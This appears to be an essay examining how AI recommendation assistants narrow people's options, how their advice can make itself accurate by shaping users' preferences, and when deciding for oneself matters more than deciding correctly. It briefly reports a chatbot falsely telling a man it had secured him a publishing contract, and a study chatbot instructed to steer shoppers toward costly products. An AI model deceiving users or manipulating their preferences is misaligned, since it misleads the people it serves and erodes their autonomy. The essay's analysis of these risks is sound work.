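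Shortlists can leave out options that a shopper would recognise. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, repeating each request 40 times per model. Five cordless drill brands appeared on all 240 lists in that category, while Craftsman, a well-known American brand, appeared on none. The outdoor clothing company L.L.Bean was also absent from all 240 lists of hiking jackets.

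Describing a need helped somewhat. When the prompts described the kind of shopper these companies try to attract, such as a weekend hobbyist rather than a professional builder, Craftsman appeared on 35% of lists and L.L.Bean on 5%. When the researchers used language from the companies' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models could evidently recommend both brands but usually left them out for the people they might suit, and a shopper would have had no sign that anything was missing. Malthouse and colleagues didn't score how well any brand fitted a shopper's needs, so we can't tell whether these lists were accurate but narrow or just not very good.

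### Does the narrowing happen to real users?

The most relevant experiment on real users is in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026). Residents of New York and New Jersey searched several thousand live events in New York City and picked the one they would most like to attend. Some used ordinary filters for date and type of event, some described what they wanted to an AI chatbot, and some could do both. A few participants could win tickets to their chosen event, and the researchers measured how much each person valued it with a method that gives people no reason to overstate or understate what they would pay.

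Participants who had both the filters and the chatbot valued their chosen event about 22% more than those who had only the chatbot. The chatbot-only group also spent 26% more time searching. Allu and Kagan attribute the difference partly to the lack of filters, which showed people what kinds of events existed. Without them, chatbot users had to guess, so they searched too narrowly or asked for things that weren't in the catalogue. They also put more effort into writing requests and less into examining the results, and often chose one of the first events listed. The chatbot did no harm to people who already knew which artist, team or venue they wanted.

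The experiment held accuracy partly constant. The researchers checked that a given query returned the same events in every version, and using a more advanced model in the chatbot made no significant difference. So people can end up with a narrower and worse choice even when the AI answers each request as well as the alternative does. But their final choices weren't equally good, and the researchers didn't measure whether people relied on the chatbot to the right degree. The results also don't show that AI search narrows people's options in general, since participants who had both the chatbot and the filters did no worse than those who had only the filters.

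Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who shopped with a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, but the products they bought had similar customer ratings. The researchers think this is partly because chatbots direct attention to established brands, whereas Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers. The experiment is weak evidence about accurate advice because ratings are a crude measure of quality and the researchers had told one of the three chatbots to steer people towards expensive products.

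Reordering options may matter much less than leaving them out. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people choose between 10 and 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Some saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order chosen by ChatGPT, and some in an order ChatGPT had personalised for them. The order made almost no difference to how varied or unusual their choices were. But everyone had access to all 150 items, sorted into categories, and had to pick several. People who pick one event after a tiring conversation with a chatbot may be less willing to read to the bottom of the list.

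### Defaults and personalisation

A recommendation presents a person with at least one option, but a default may leave them considering none, because it takes effect unless they act. The main example in Koralus (2025), *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan automatically and lets them opt out. Some people stay in the plan because they never look at the paperwork. An assistant that renews a phone contract or reorders groceries can have the same effect. If it renews the right contract every year, its user has no reason to check and may never find out what other contracts are available.

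Personalisation can narrow someone's choices because it makes predictions more accurate. Suppose a person is in the mood for jazz on 60% of their evenings out and for theatre on the other 40%, and an assistant can't tell which they want on a given evening. If it recommends jazz 60% of the time and theatre 40% of the time, it matches their mood on 52% of evenings (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always recommends jazz, it matches their mood on 60% of evenings but never mentions theatre. A user who told it their mood each time would avoid this, but one who just accepted its suggestions would build up a record of going only to jazz, which would make jazz look like an even safer prediction next time.

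Matz and colleagues found a pattern like this in a study of 1,000 Facebook users' profiles. They repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that a user already followed and asked it to choose one. In the personalised version, the model also received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a short profile. The researchers compared the 50 pages it picked for each user with a random selection from the same pairs. The personalised picks were less evenly spread across topics such as sport, music and television than the random ones, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Without personal information, the difference was about 0.2.

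This design comes unusually close to holding accuracy constant. The user had chosen to follow both pages in every pair, so the model could hardly pick something they disliked, yet the range of interests reflected in its choices still shrank. The effects were fairly small, though, and we don't know which page in each pair the user liked more. Because nobody used the agent, the study shows what it would choose for people, but not whether they would stop considering the options it left out.

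Personalisation becomes a more obvious problem if it prevents people from changing direction. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment with 360 people to test assistants that departed from an instruction because of an earlier conversation. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% of participants sent the letter, including 11 who said they had still wanted to cancel. Those 11 got the wrong letter, so this is a failure of accuracy and bears only indirectly on good recommendations. A good personal assistant would need to treat someone's past choices as evidence of what they want now, and set that evidence aside when they say otherwise.

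### When everyone gets the same good list

One person can consider more options than before while people as a group consider fewer. Suppose 100 newcomers with the same criteria are looking for a flat, and each would have considered two of the 20 available, chosen at random. Together they would almost certainly have considered all 20. If the assistant recommends the same three to everyone, each person considers one more flat, but the group considers 17 fewer. This would also harm most of the newcomers directly, because only one of them can rent the best flat. People don't compete for films or books in this way, so any harm there would have to come from everyone considering the same ones.

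Evidence that AI makes people's choices more alike doesn't show that it narrows what each person considers. Matz and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found that they can move in opposite directions. In the Facebook study, the model without personal information pushed users more towards popular pages, but the personalised model narrowed each user's range of topics more. Personalisation may keep people's choices from becoming like everyone else's by keeping them closer to what each person chose before.

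*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), probably the best-known study of sameness in AI output, collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river. The study measured similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

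Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison makes the models look more uniform than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. This leaves some excess similarity, but much less than the original comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues do, however, describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

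Neither team has a reliable human comparison, which is a more basic problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the metaphors for time in a set of the original responses used a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, so 100 people might have answered much the same way. The researchers collected human answers but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Neither study held accuracy constant, since a metaphor about time can't be correct, and neither involved users. The models' similarity would matter for consideration sets if people asked several AI systems hoping for different suggestions, because they might get the same one several times.

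The evidence of collective narrowing is better in science, although it has little to do with recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify the 310,957 that had used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the other papers. The researchers measured this by mapping papers so that similar topics were close together, then checking how widely samples of each type were spread.

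This resembles the newcomers who each gained a flat while the group lost 17, but the cause is different. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data because the methods work best there. The scientists weren't taking an AI's advice on which topics to study. Most of the papers also used methods that predate generative AI. The researchers observed scientists' choices instead of assigning them, so people who already worked on popular subjects may have been more likely to use AI. The study didn't hold accuracy constant, and it measured what scientists published, not what they had considered.

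AI doesn't always concentrate attention. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment by The Washington Post with 37,561 readers who searched its website in late 2024. Some saw only search results, while others saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five articles. The paper reports that the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased their consumption of shared information. Both groups searched the same articles with the same underlying system, but that doesn't hold the accuracy of the answers constant. An answer that cites five articles may lead people to some they would never have searched for, as the list of flats did for the newcomer.

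### Is good steering still a threat to autonomy?

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to people, including which ones they see, in what order and with what default. Nudging means changing it to influence people without removing any options. Koralus argues that nudging by AI threatens autonomy even if it steers people towards good choices. He doesn't think people should simply refuse the help, because modern life presents so many decisions that without AI they may become unable to act effectively and so lose agency. But if AI systems arrange most of their choices, the priorities that determine how their lives go will no longer be their own.

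Koralus thinks AI makes this worse than older nudges did. A pension default affects one decision every few years, but an assistant could affect nearly every decision a person makes. Personalisation makes its influence harder to challenge, because people who each see something different have no shared experience to complain about. Most importantly, every recommendation relies on some model of how the world works and what counts as a good result. People who see only the options an AI has selected have fewer chances to think about what was good about the others, so they learn less from their decisions.

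Koralus illustrates this with pensions. For much of the 20th century, many employees could rely on their employer's pension without thinking about it. When those schemes became less generous, people who had never planned for retirement were badly prepared to start. An automatic plan may suit most employees today, but it keeps them from learning to plan, and it may no longer suit them when the economy changes. Koralus therefore thinks we should judge a default partly by its effect on people's ability to adapt, not only by whether it's correct now.

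The usual reply comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Koralus quotes. Sunstein argues that choice architecture is inevitable. An employer has to enrol people automatically, leave them out automatically or make them choose, and each of these affects what they do. Likewise, an assistant that lists three of the 20 flats leaves out 17, and if it lists all 20, some will still be at the top. Even without an assistant, the newcomer's options would depend on which flats a colleague happened to mention.

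Koralus answers that this stretches the term "choice architecture" too far. Sunstein counts even a sunny day or a steep hill, which Koralus compares to calling a rainforest a garden because plants grow there in some arrangement. Old cities have a layout even though nobody planned it. Koralus also points out that for many decisions, people make about the same choices when the same options are presented differently, so presentation doesn't always steer them significantly.

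Sunstein seems right that there is no neutral way to show someone three options out of 20. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but influences can still differ in ways that matter. The newcomer would learn of different flats from a colleague, a local newspaper and a sign in a window, and none of these sources would also suggest jobs, holidays and friends. An assistant that suggested all of these would have far more influence over the newcomer's life than any of those sources, even if each of its suggestions was better.

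Koralus says in reply to Sunstein that presentation often makes little difference to what people choose. If so, nudging by AI should be less dangerous than he fears. He could answer that defaults and omissions influence people more than wording does, which may well be true, but he offers no measurements of how AI systems affect people's choices. Many of his worries also concern systems that a government or company controls centrally for its own purposes, and apply less to an assistant that works only for its user.

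The argument about adapting is also partly about accuracy. If the assistant kept up with every change in the economy and in the user's life, the user would never suffer for having lost the ability to plan alone. Koralus doubts that a central system would keep up, and he may be right, but then its advice would no longer be accurate. His remaining concern is that people discover what they value partly by making decisions. The newcomer who asked for quiet streets and views only flats there may never find out that they would have liked living above a busy market.

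## What if there is no right answer for the AI to be accurate about?

The newcomer who asked for quiet streets may not have had a settled preference about noise. Suppose they would come to love either a quiet street or the bustle above a market after living there for a year. Then it's unclear what an assistant would have to be accurate about to recommend the right flat. By contrast, the cost of an insurance plan next year doesn't depend on what the AI predicted, so anyone can check the prediction against the actual cost.

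Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI as much as its reliability warrants. To do that, a user needs some idea of how often the AI is right, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the advice itself. There may be no such standard for decisions about what to value or what sort of person to become.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to decisions it doesn't suit. They borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the person knows the options, the possible outcomes and their own goals, and could in principle find out the odds if they don't know them. In a large-world problem, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown and may be unknowable. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous"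 to apply that theory to large-world problems.

Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was accurate and the hiker was right to believe it, so a measure of calibration would show no problem. But path length may have been the wrong thing to ask about, and turning back or waiting for the fog to clear might have been better.

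The hike is a weaker example than it looks. Benk and Sokol call the question of which path avoids a head injury ill-specified or unanswerable, but a ranger with accident records could estimate the risk on each path. The hiker also had a fairly settled goal of getting home safely. In Lee and See's terms, trusting the tool about distance but not about safety would have been calibrated. The example still shows that someone can rely correctly on the answer to the wrong question.

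Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration needs a stable reference point, and that an AI may change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which its user judges it. A tool's advice may change a person's taste in streets, for example, though not the length of a path. They say that experimenters usually avoid this problem by making the task artificially stable.

A question that has no answer yet is different from one whose answer nobody can find out yet. A forecast of the job market in 2050 will turn out right or wrong, so reliance on it can in principle be calibrated, even though nobody can measure that calibration today. But whether nursing would suit someone who has never looked after anyone may not have an answer yet, because it may depend partly on how nursing changes them.

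### Three levels of a decision

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which an AI can help. Take an accountant who is thinking of retraining as a nurse:

- **Choice:** Which of the available options is best? The accountant might ask which of two nursing courses to take.
- **Strategy:** How should the person decide? The accountant could follow the assistant's advice, ask friends who are nurses, or spend a week on a ward first.
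- **Structure:** What is the decision about? The accountant may want more useful work, or may only want to get away from a bad manager, in which case nursing is one option among many.

Following an AI's advice is only one way to make a decision, so whether to trust it is a question of strategy. Experiments on calibration mostly leave out how people structure a decision, because the researchers have already done that for them. Participants get a fixed set of options, one of them correct, and accept or reject what the AI says. Benk and Sokol cite the decision researchers Keren and Bruine de Bruin, who think the decision itself is nearly trivial once someone has laid out the problem this way.

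They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues' framework, which requires a known payoff for every outcome. The payoff can include anything the accountant cares about, but the accountant would need to know how much each thing matters to them, and may still be trying to work that out.

Benk and Sokol don't propose a measure of their own, and concede that judging decisions by how they were made is difficult. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after the injury, however sensibly the hiker made it.

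### What the AI can still get right

Very few personal decisions are entirely large-world problems, which is probably the best reply to Benk and Sokol. The accountant can check what the course costs, how many applicants get in, how many students drop out and what nurses earn. People ruin their plans by getting such facts wrong. An accountant who relies on an accurate AI for these, as much as its record warrants, will decide better than one who guesses. Even an assistant that can't determine whether nursing is worthwhile might save the accountant from a course that employers don't recognise.

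However, the checkable parts aren't enough to make the decision. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that retraining will take three years, cost $40,000 and leave the accountant earning $900 a month less. One person would gladly accept that to work with patients and another wouldn't, although the prediction is equally accurate for both. If the accountant already knows how much working with patients matters to them, they can use the prediction to decide. But if they ask the assistant how much it should matter, its accuracy about tuition fees gives them little reason to accept the answer.

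The assistant might also predict, "You'll be glad you did this." The accountant can report in five years whether they are glad, but following the advice may be what makes them glad.

### How advice can make itself accurate

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when making it changes the thing predicted. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, such a prediction can either undermine itself or become self-fulfilling. For example, an AI giving personal advice might predict that the user will endorse an option. The user might then act on the prediction, get used to the result and come to prefer it. If they then reported that the AI was right, the prediction could be recorded as a success.

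Calibration can't rule out that a forecast influenced the outcome it predicted. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would respond to them and prove them wrong. In 1954, other economists proved that calibrated forecasts exist despite these responses. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently, and that the forecaster can look like "just a great predictor" with no influence on events.

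He also gives an example in which calibrated forecasts are nearly useless. Let p be the predicted probability of some event. The true probability then follows the prediction almost exactly:

Pr(event) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5

A forecaster who switches at random between predicting 50% and just over 50% is calibrated, since the small errors cancel out. But these forecasts don't help identify who will experience the event, and their average squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting 0% causes the event to happen only 1% of the time, and always predicting 100% causes it to happen 99% of the time. In both cases, the average squared error falls to 0.01.

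Suppose the event in Perdomo's abstract example is that someone enjoys nursing. "You'll hate it" and "you'll love it" would then be equally accurate, and both would be far more accurate than an honest "it could go either way". Developers who rewarded an assistant only for accuracy would be rewarding it for steering people. Real people are surely much less suggestible than this, so the example shows that such steering is possible but not that it is likely.

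### A hundred newcomers and two kinds of street

In a less extreme case, measured accuracy can rise because the users changed. Suppose 100 newcomers are choosing where to live. On arrival, 60 would prefer a lively street and 40 a quiet one. The assistant can't tell who prefers which, so it recommends a quiet street to everyone. They all follow the advice, and a year later the developer asks whether they now prefer the kind of street they live on.

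Let *a* be the share of people whose tastes the advice fitted on arrival, and *s* the share of the others who come round to it within the year. If nobody who liked the street at first goes off it, the accuracy that the developer measures is:

measured accuracy = a + s(1 − a)

Most people get used to quiet, so say that *s* is 75%. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 85%, even though the assistant has learned nothing about anyone. The table compares this with an assistant that recommends lively streets to everyone, assuming that only 10% of quiet-lovers get used to noise.

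| Advice to everyone | Fits tastes on arrival | Come round within a year | Fits tastes a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Lively street | 60 | 4 | 64 |

Which street is the better recommendation depends on whether we judge by the tastes people arrived with, which favor the lively street, or the tastes they ended up with, which favor the quiet one. A new user who hears that 85% of earlier users were glad, and is 85% confident of being glad too, is perfectly calibrated about that. But if we judge by the tastes people arrive with, the same user is overrelying on an assistant that is wrong more often than right.

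The developer wouldn't notice the problem by checking the advice against the survey. Among people sent to quiet streets, 85 prefer quiet, so recommending lively streets would seem to suit only 15. Among people sent to lively streets, 64 prefer them, so that advice looks right too. Whichever recommendation the developer launched first, the data would support keeping it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model "performatively stable" when its predictions are the best ones for the data they produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that in some self-fulfilling cases, stability is "a vacuous guarantee of performance".

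An assistant that could tell what each newcomer liked on arrival would avoid the conflict, since its advice would fit everyone both then and a year later. But if everyone eventually got used to quiet, the assistant that recommended it to all of them would also reach 100% after a year, so a survey taken then would score both assistants the same. And if some newcomers had no preference on arrival, there would be nothing for even a perfect assistant to detect.

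### Do preferences really settle around advice?

The figure of 75% is invented, and the evidence that anything like this happens is mixed. In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, viewers saw a recommender system's rating of a television programme and gave their own after watching. Their ratings shifted towards the system's. The size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. If people give more weight to a system they think is reliable, correctly trusting an accurate one would make them easier to influence. But the researchers deliberately varied the displayed ratings, so this is only indirect evidence about accurate advice. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues add in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the shifted ratings then go back into the system as data about what people like.

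Choosing something may also change how much people like it. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes the usual experiment, in which people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate them again. They then tend to prefer the one they chose. But Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that many of these studies share a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen had pointed out. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may have liked the chosen item slightly more all along, and the second rating may only reveal this. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review later work and conclude that choices do change preferences, mostly when the preferences were initially weak or uncertain. People are probably most likely to ask for advice in those cases.

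People may infer their preferences from a choice even if they didn't make it themselves. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which experimenters secretly switched the jam people had picked, and people then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The paper suggests that people often work out what they like by looking at what they have chosen. Someone who took a quiet flat because an assistant listed it might later say they chose it because they love quiet.

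These experiments concern things like jam and television programmes, mostly over short periods. They make it plausible that career advice could confirm itself, but none followed anyone through a change of career. They do give a reason to distrust the obvious evidence that advice worked. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots. A user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices don't prove that the user had the preference from the start.

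Some of the newcomers who changed their minds may have discovered that they had liked quiet all along. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that people learn who they are largely through other people's advice, and that it can be rational to base major life decisions on recommendations. In one example, a mother asks a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. She may know something about him that he hasn't noticed. If an assistant also points out something true that a person hadn't noticed, its advice was accurate from the start and the person has gained self-knowledge. Brown adds that people need to know why they got a recommendation, because unexplained ones can lead them to wrong conclusions about themselves.

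Researchers could sometimes separate discovery from adaptation by having newcomers spend a year on each kind of street, in random order. If people were discovering fixed tastes, the order shouldn't affect which street they end up preferring. This test only works for decisions that can be undone.

### Choosing who to become

The problem is most serious for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative choices. As Ji (2026) explains in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning a person can't know what they are like without having them. Some are also personally transformative, because they may change the person's values and identity. Having a first child, Paul's best-known example, can be both.

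Suppose an accountant is considering becoming a nurse, and an AI with excellent data on such choices correctly says that 85% of similar people who became nurses are glad they did. It might also be true that 85% of similar people who stayed in accounting are glad they stayed. Each group is judging partly by what people in that job come to care about, so the accountant can believe both figures with exactly the right confidence and be no closer to a decision.

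Such predictions would be more useful if they differed a lot between paths. If only 20% of the nurses were glad, most people would see that as a good reason not to retrain. But even a large difference might show only that one path changes people more thoroughly. Nearly everyone who stays in a sect may be glad they joined, but few outsiders would see that as a reason to join.

Some standards may stay the same through the change, though. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and describe the values as relatively persistent. The accountant might come to like night shifts but still want to see their children in the evenings. An AI can be right or wrong about how a nurse's hours would affect those evenings, even if the accountant's other preferences change. So even a transformative choice may leave some room for calibrated reliance,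 but there is less room when the choice could change more of the person's values.

Ji thinks the greater danger is that AI changes how people enter a new life. Ji adapts three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they face a life-changing decision as their own, knowing what they are giving up. They *convert* when something overrides their agency and pushes them into new values, and they *drift* when they become committed through a series of small steps without noticing. An assistant that ranks careers, drafts the application and fills in the forms could let someone drift while they appear to be choosing. Whether someone opted or drifted doesn't depend on how things turn out, since a person may be happy in a life they drifted into. So the argument would apply even if the assistant's predictions were excellent.

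Ji accepts that predictions help with the ordinary parts of a decision, such as estimating the chance of admission, but doesn't think that stating uncertainty solves the rest. A system could give an accurate margin of error and still present a possible future as though its worth to the person were already settled.

All of this is argument rather than evidence. Ji reports no experiment, and in the paper's most striking case the AI was inaccurate. A chatbot falsely told a security guard in Guangdong, who wrote poems in his spare time, that it had negotiated a publishing contract for him. Ji also doesn't show that people who consult an AI drift more than others do. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career only to please her parents, with no AI involved. Ji replies that AI is different because it turns many loose influences into one fast and coherent path. This is plausible, but someone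 would have to measure whether AI has this effect.

### When is a change of values one's own?

If people's values are bound to change, it would help to know which changes are compatible with autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that acting on your current values isn't enough to make a decision authentic, because those values may have come from a process that bypassed you. The paper proposes that people must at least be able to become aware that their values have shifted. Otherwise they can't judge whether the shift fits their practical identity, the central commitments that shape how they see the world and act.

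This condition helps with the newcomers, because someone who notices that they have started turning down invitations to noisy places can ask whether they want to be like that. But it is fairly weak, since most people could notice such a change if a friend pointed it out, so nearly any shift might pass. And if living quietly has also changed their central commitments, they'll be judging the change by standards that came from living quietly.

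The experiments Buijsman and colleagues cite are about biased AI, so they bear only indirectly on accurate advice. In one, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased assistant kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. This change lasted, but it was in judgments of fact rather than values. In another, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their opinions afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues "postulate" a gradual build-up of inauthentic values from evidence like this, but nobody in these studies used an AI for long enough to test that.

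The awareness condition is more useful here than the experiments because it does not require the AI to have been wrong. An assistant could predict perfectly what its user will come to value, and the user could still be unable to see that the assistant caused them to value it. Sharma and colleagues' measure of inauthentic value judgments would also have trouble detecting this influence, since by then the judgments would match the user's values.

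### Is this calibrated reliance at all?

The answer depends on what counts as the AI being right. If a person has a settled value that the advice won't change, the AI can be right or wrong about what that value implies, and calibration works much as it does for insurance. It works the same way for the parts of larger decisions that can be checked.

When following an AI's advice would change a person's values, the advice can be judged by at least two standards, the values they have now and the values they would end up with. If both favour the same option, the person can rely on the AI without choosing between them. If they conflict, as they did for the newcomers, there is no single answer to whether the person's reliance is well calibrated until someone picks a standard. If the person has no relevant values yet, only the later values can serve as the standard, and the advice helps to create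 them.

Calibration is often undefined for the decision as a whole, so these cases mostly aren't examples of calibrated reliance that disempowers. An accountant who lets an assistant decide what they should care about may well lose some autonomy, but their reliance can't be called calibrated when there was no right amount of it.

The important exception is when developers and users treat later satisfaction as the test of good advice, which they may do because it's easy to measure. Calibration is then well defined, and a user can be perfectly calibrated while the assistant determines what they come to value. Anyone who accepts this test and thinks autonomy means living by one's own values should count this reliance as disempowering even though it is calibrated. To reject the test, the accountant would have to decide whether to be guided by the person they are now or the person they might become,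 and a longer record of satisfied users wouldn't help them decide.

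## When is deciding for oneself worth more than deciding correctly?

A person may want to make a decision alone even when it has a right answer that an AI can find. Most people would rather choose a present for someone they love than let an AI choose a better one. This wish counts only as a source of mistakes in measures of calibrated reliance.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, an essay from 2006, asks how it can ever be right to subject one's will to someone else's. He answers that it can be right when two conditions hold:

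- **Normal justification condition:** the person acts better on the reasons they already have by trying to follow the authority than by acting on those reasons directly.
- **Independence condition:** in the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz was mainly thinking of governments and laws, and an AI assistant has no right to be obeyed. But he treats obeying an authority as one of several ways to act well without weighing every case, along with taking advice and setting an alarm clock. His conditions can therefore apply to following an AI too.

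The first condition is close to calibrated reliance. In the earlier insurance example, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, following the AI gives the user a better chance of getting the cheaper plan they already wanted. The condition depends on whether following works, whatever the follower believes. But Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, points out that in some of his writing Raz also seems to require a reliable belief that the authority meets his conditions. With that addition, a person who properly follows an authority looks a lot like a calibrated user.

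Calibration does not address Raz's second condition. A user may know exactly how often an AI is right and still have good reason to decide without it. If Raz does require a reliable belief about both conditions, the user must also judge correctly how much deciding for themselves matters, and no measure of calibration tests that judgment.

### Partners, votes and drug doses

Raz illustrates his conditions with laws on medicines. Experts know better than he does which drugs are dangerous, and he has no particular reason to settle such questions himself. He contrasts this with deciding whether to have a treatment, a choice people may well feel should be theirs. Choosing a drug's dose is similar to judging its safety. If an accurate AI recommends 40 milligrams instead of 60, few patients would lose anything by not working out the dose themselves.

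Choosing for oneself can matter more than choosing correctly in marriage, at least in some cultures. Raz notes that parents choose their children's spouses in some cultures, while in others only the couple has a say. Where the choice is the couple's, people can't enter a marriage through an agent or on a superior's orders. Someone there could reasonably let an AI suggest whom to meet. But if they proposed only because the AI had predicted a happy marriage, their partner might fairly wonder whether they had chosen at all.

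The condition also seems to fail for religious faith. A person who joined a church because an AI correctly predicted they would be happier there would not yet have faith just by belonging to the congregation.

Voting is less clear. An election is supposed to collect citizens' own judgments, and a voter who asks an assistant whom to support contributes the assistant's judgment instead. However, voting badly can harm other people, which is why Enoch thought he should adopt his colleague's opinion in wartime. But a single vote very rarely changes the result, so the expected harm from one mistaken vote is usually small. This makes it easier to justify relying on one's own judgment when voting than when choosing a child's medicine.

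Raz also mentions decisions that people should make for practice. Parents let children decide more and more for themselves, even when the parents would choose better, because the children will often have nobody else to rely on later. This reason is partly about accuracy, since making some worse decisions now helps the child make better ones as an adult.

### Why people want to choose

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three ways that having a choice can be valuable. The first is predictive. Scanlon usually wants to order his own food because he is likely to pick something he'll enjoy. But this value depends on the alternatives, and in an unfamiliar kind of restaurant he might eat better if a knowledgeable friend ordered for him. An AI that predicts his tastes better than he does would remove this reason to choose for himself.

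The second kind is demonstrative value. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would probably choose a better one. The present means more if it reflects his feelings and his memory of what she likes. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, even if someone else could do it better, and he feels this more strongly about his career and how to live. An AI's accuracy doesn't affect this reason, because even a perfect present chosen by the AI would not show that he had thought about her.

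The third is symbolic value. Where people normally make a choice for themselves, someone who doesn't make it can seem incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and eat a worse one, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food. A later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013), gives the example of teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers choose their clothes. Symbolic value depends on what other people expect. If nearly everyone let an AI choose their insurance, doing so would no longer suggest incompetence, and this reason for choosing for oneself would disappear.

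Having a choice can also be bad for someone. Scanlon might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because the result would seem to reveal how he weighs loyalty against merit. He also mentions Sophie, whom a guard forced to choose which of her children would live. He thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen.

### Putting a value on deciding for oneself

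One way to extend calibration is to include the value of deciding in the payoff that Guo and colleagues' framework uses. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and deciding for oneself is worth λ (lambda):

payoff = (1 if the answer is correct) + (λ if the user made the decision)

Here λ should include demonstrative and symbolic value but not predictive value, which the first term already covers. In the insurance example, a user who never consults the AI gets an average of 0.70 + λ per decision, while one who hands every decision over gets 0.90. So ignoring the AI is worthwhile if:

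0.70 + λ > 0.90, or λ > 0.20

Now suppose that the user has formed an answer, looked at the AI's and found that they disagree. As before, this happens in 34 of every 100 comparisons, with the AI right in 27 and the user in 7. Overriding the AI is worthwhile if:

7/34 + λ > 27/34, or λ > 20/34 ≈ 0.59

If the more expensive plan costs $300 a year extra, these thresholds are $60 and about $176. A user who ignores the AI gets 20 fewer answers right over 100 decisions, or 0.20 per decision. A user who overrides it after every disagreement also gets 20 fewer right, but over only 34 decisions, or about 0.59 per decision. The second threshold is higher because it leaves out the 66 decisions where the user and the AI agree, in which deciding alone loses nothing. After seeing the AI disagree, a user knows that following their own judgment in this decision is likely to cost them money.

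Someone whose λ is 0.4 should therefore decide alone rather than hand everything over, but should still follow the AI if they see it disagree. They may do even better by forming an answer first and switching only when the AI disagrees. If an answer they reached themselves still counts as their own when the AI agrees, they get 90 correct answers and make 66 of the 100 decisions themselves. The table gives total payoffs for 100 comparisons.

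| What the user does | Correct answers | Own decisions | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands every decision to the AI | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Never consults the AI | 70 | 100 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| Answers first, follows the AI if they disagree | 90 | 66 | 96.6 | 116.4 | 136.2 |

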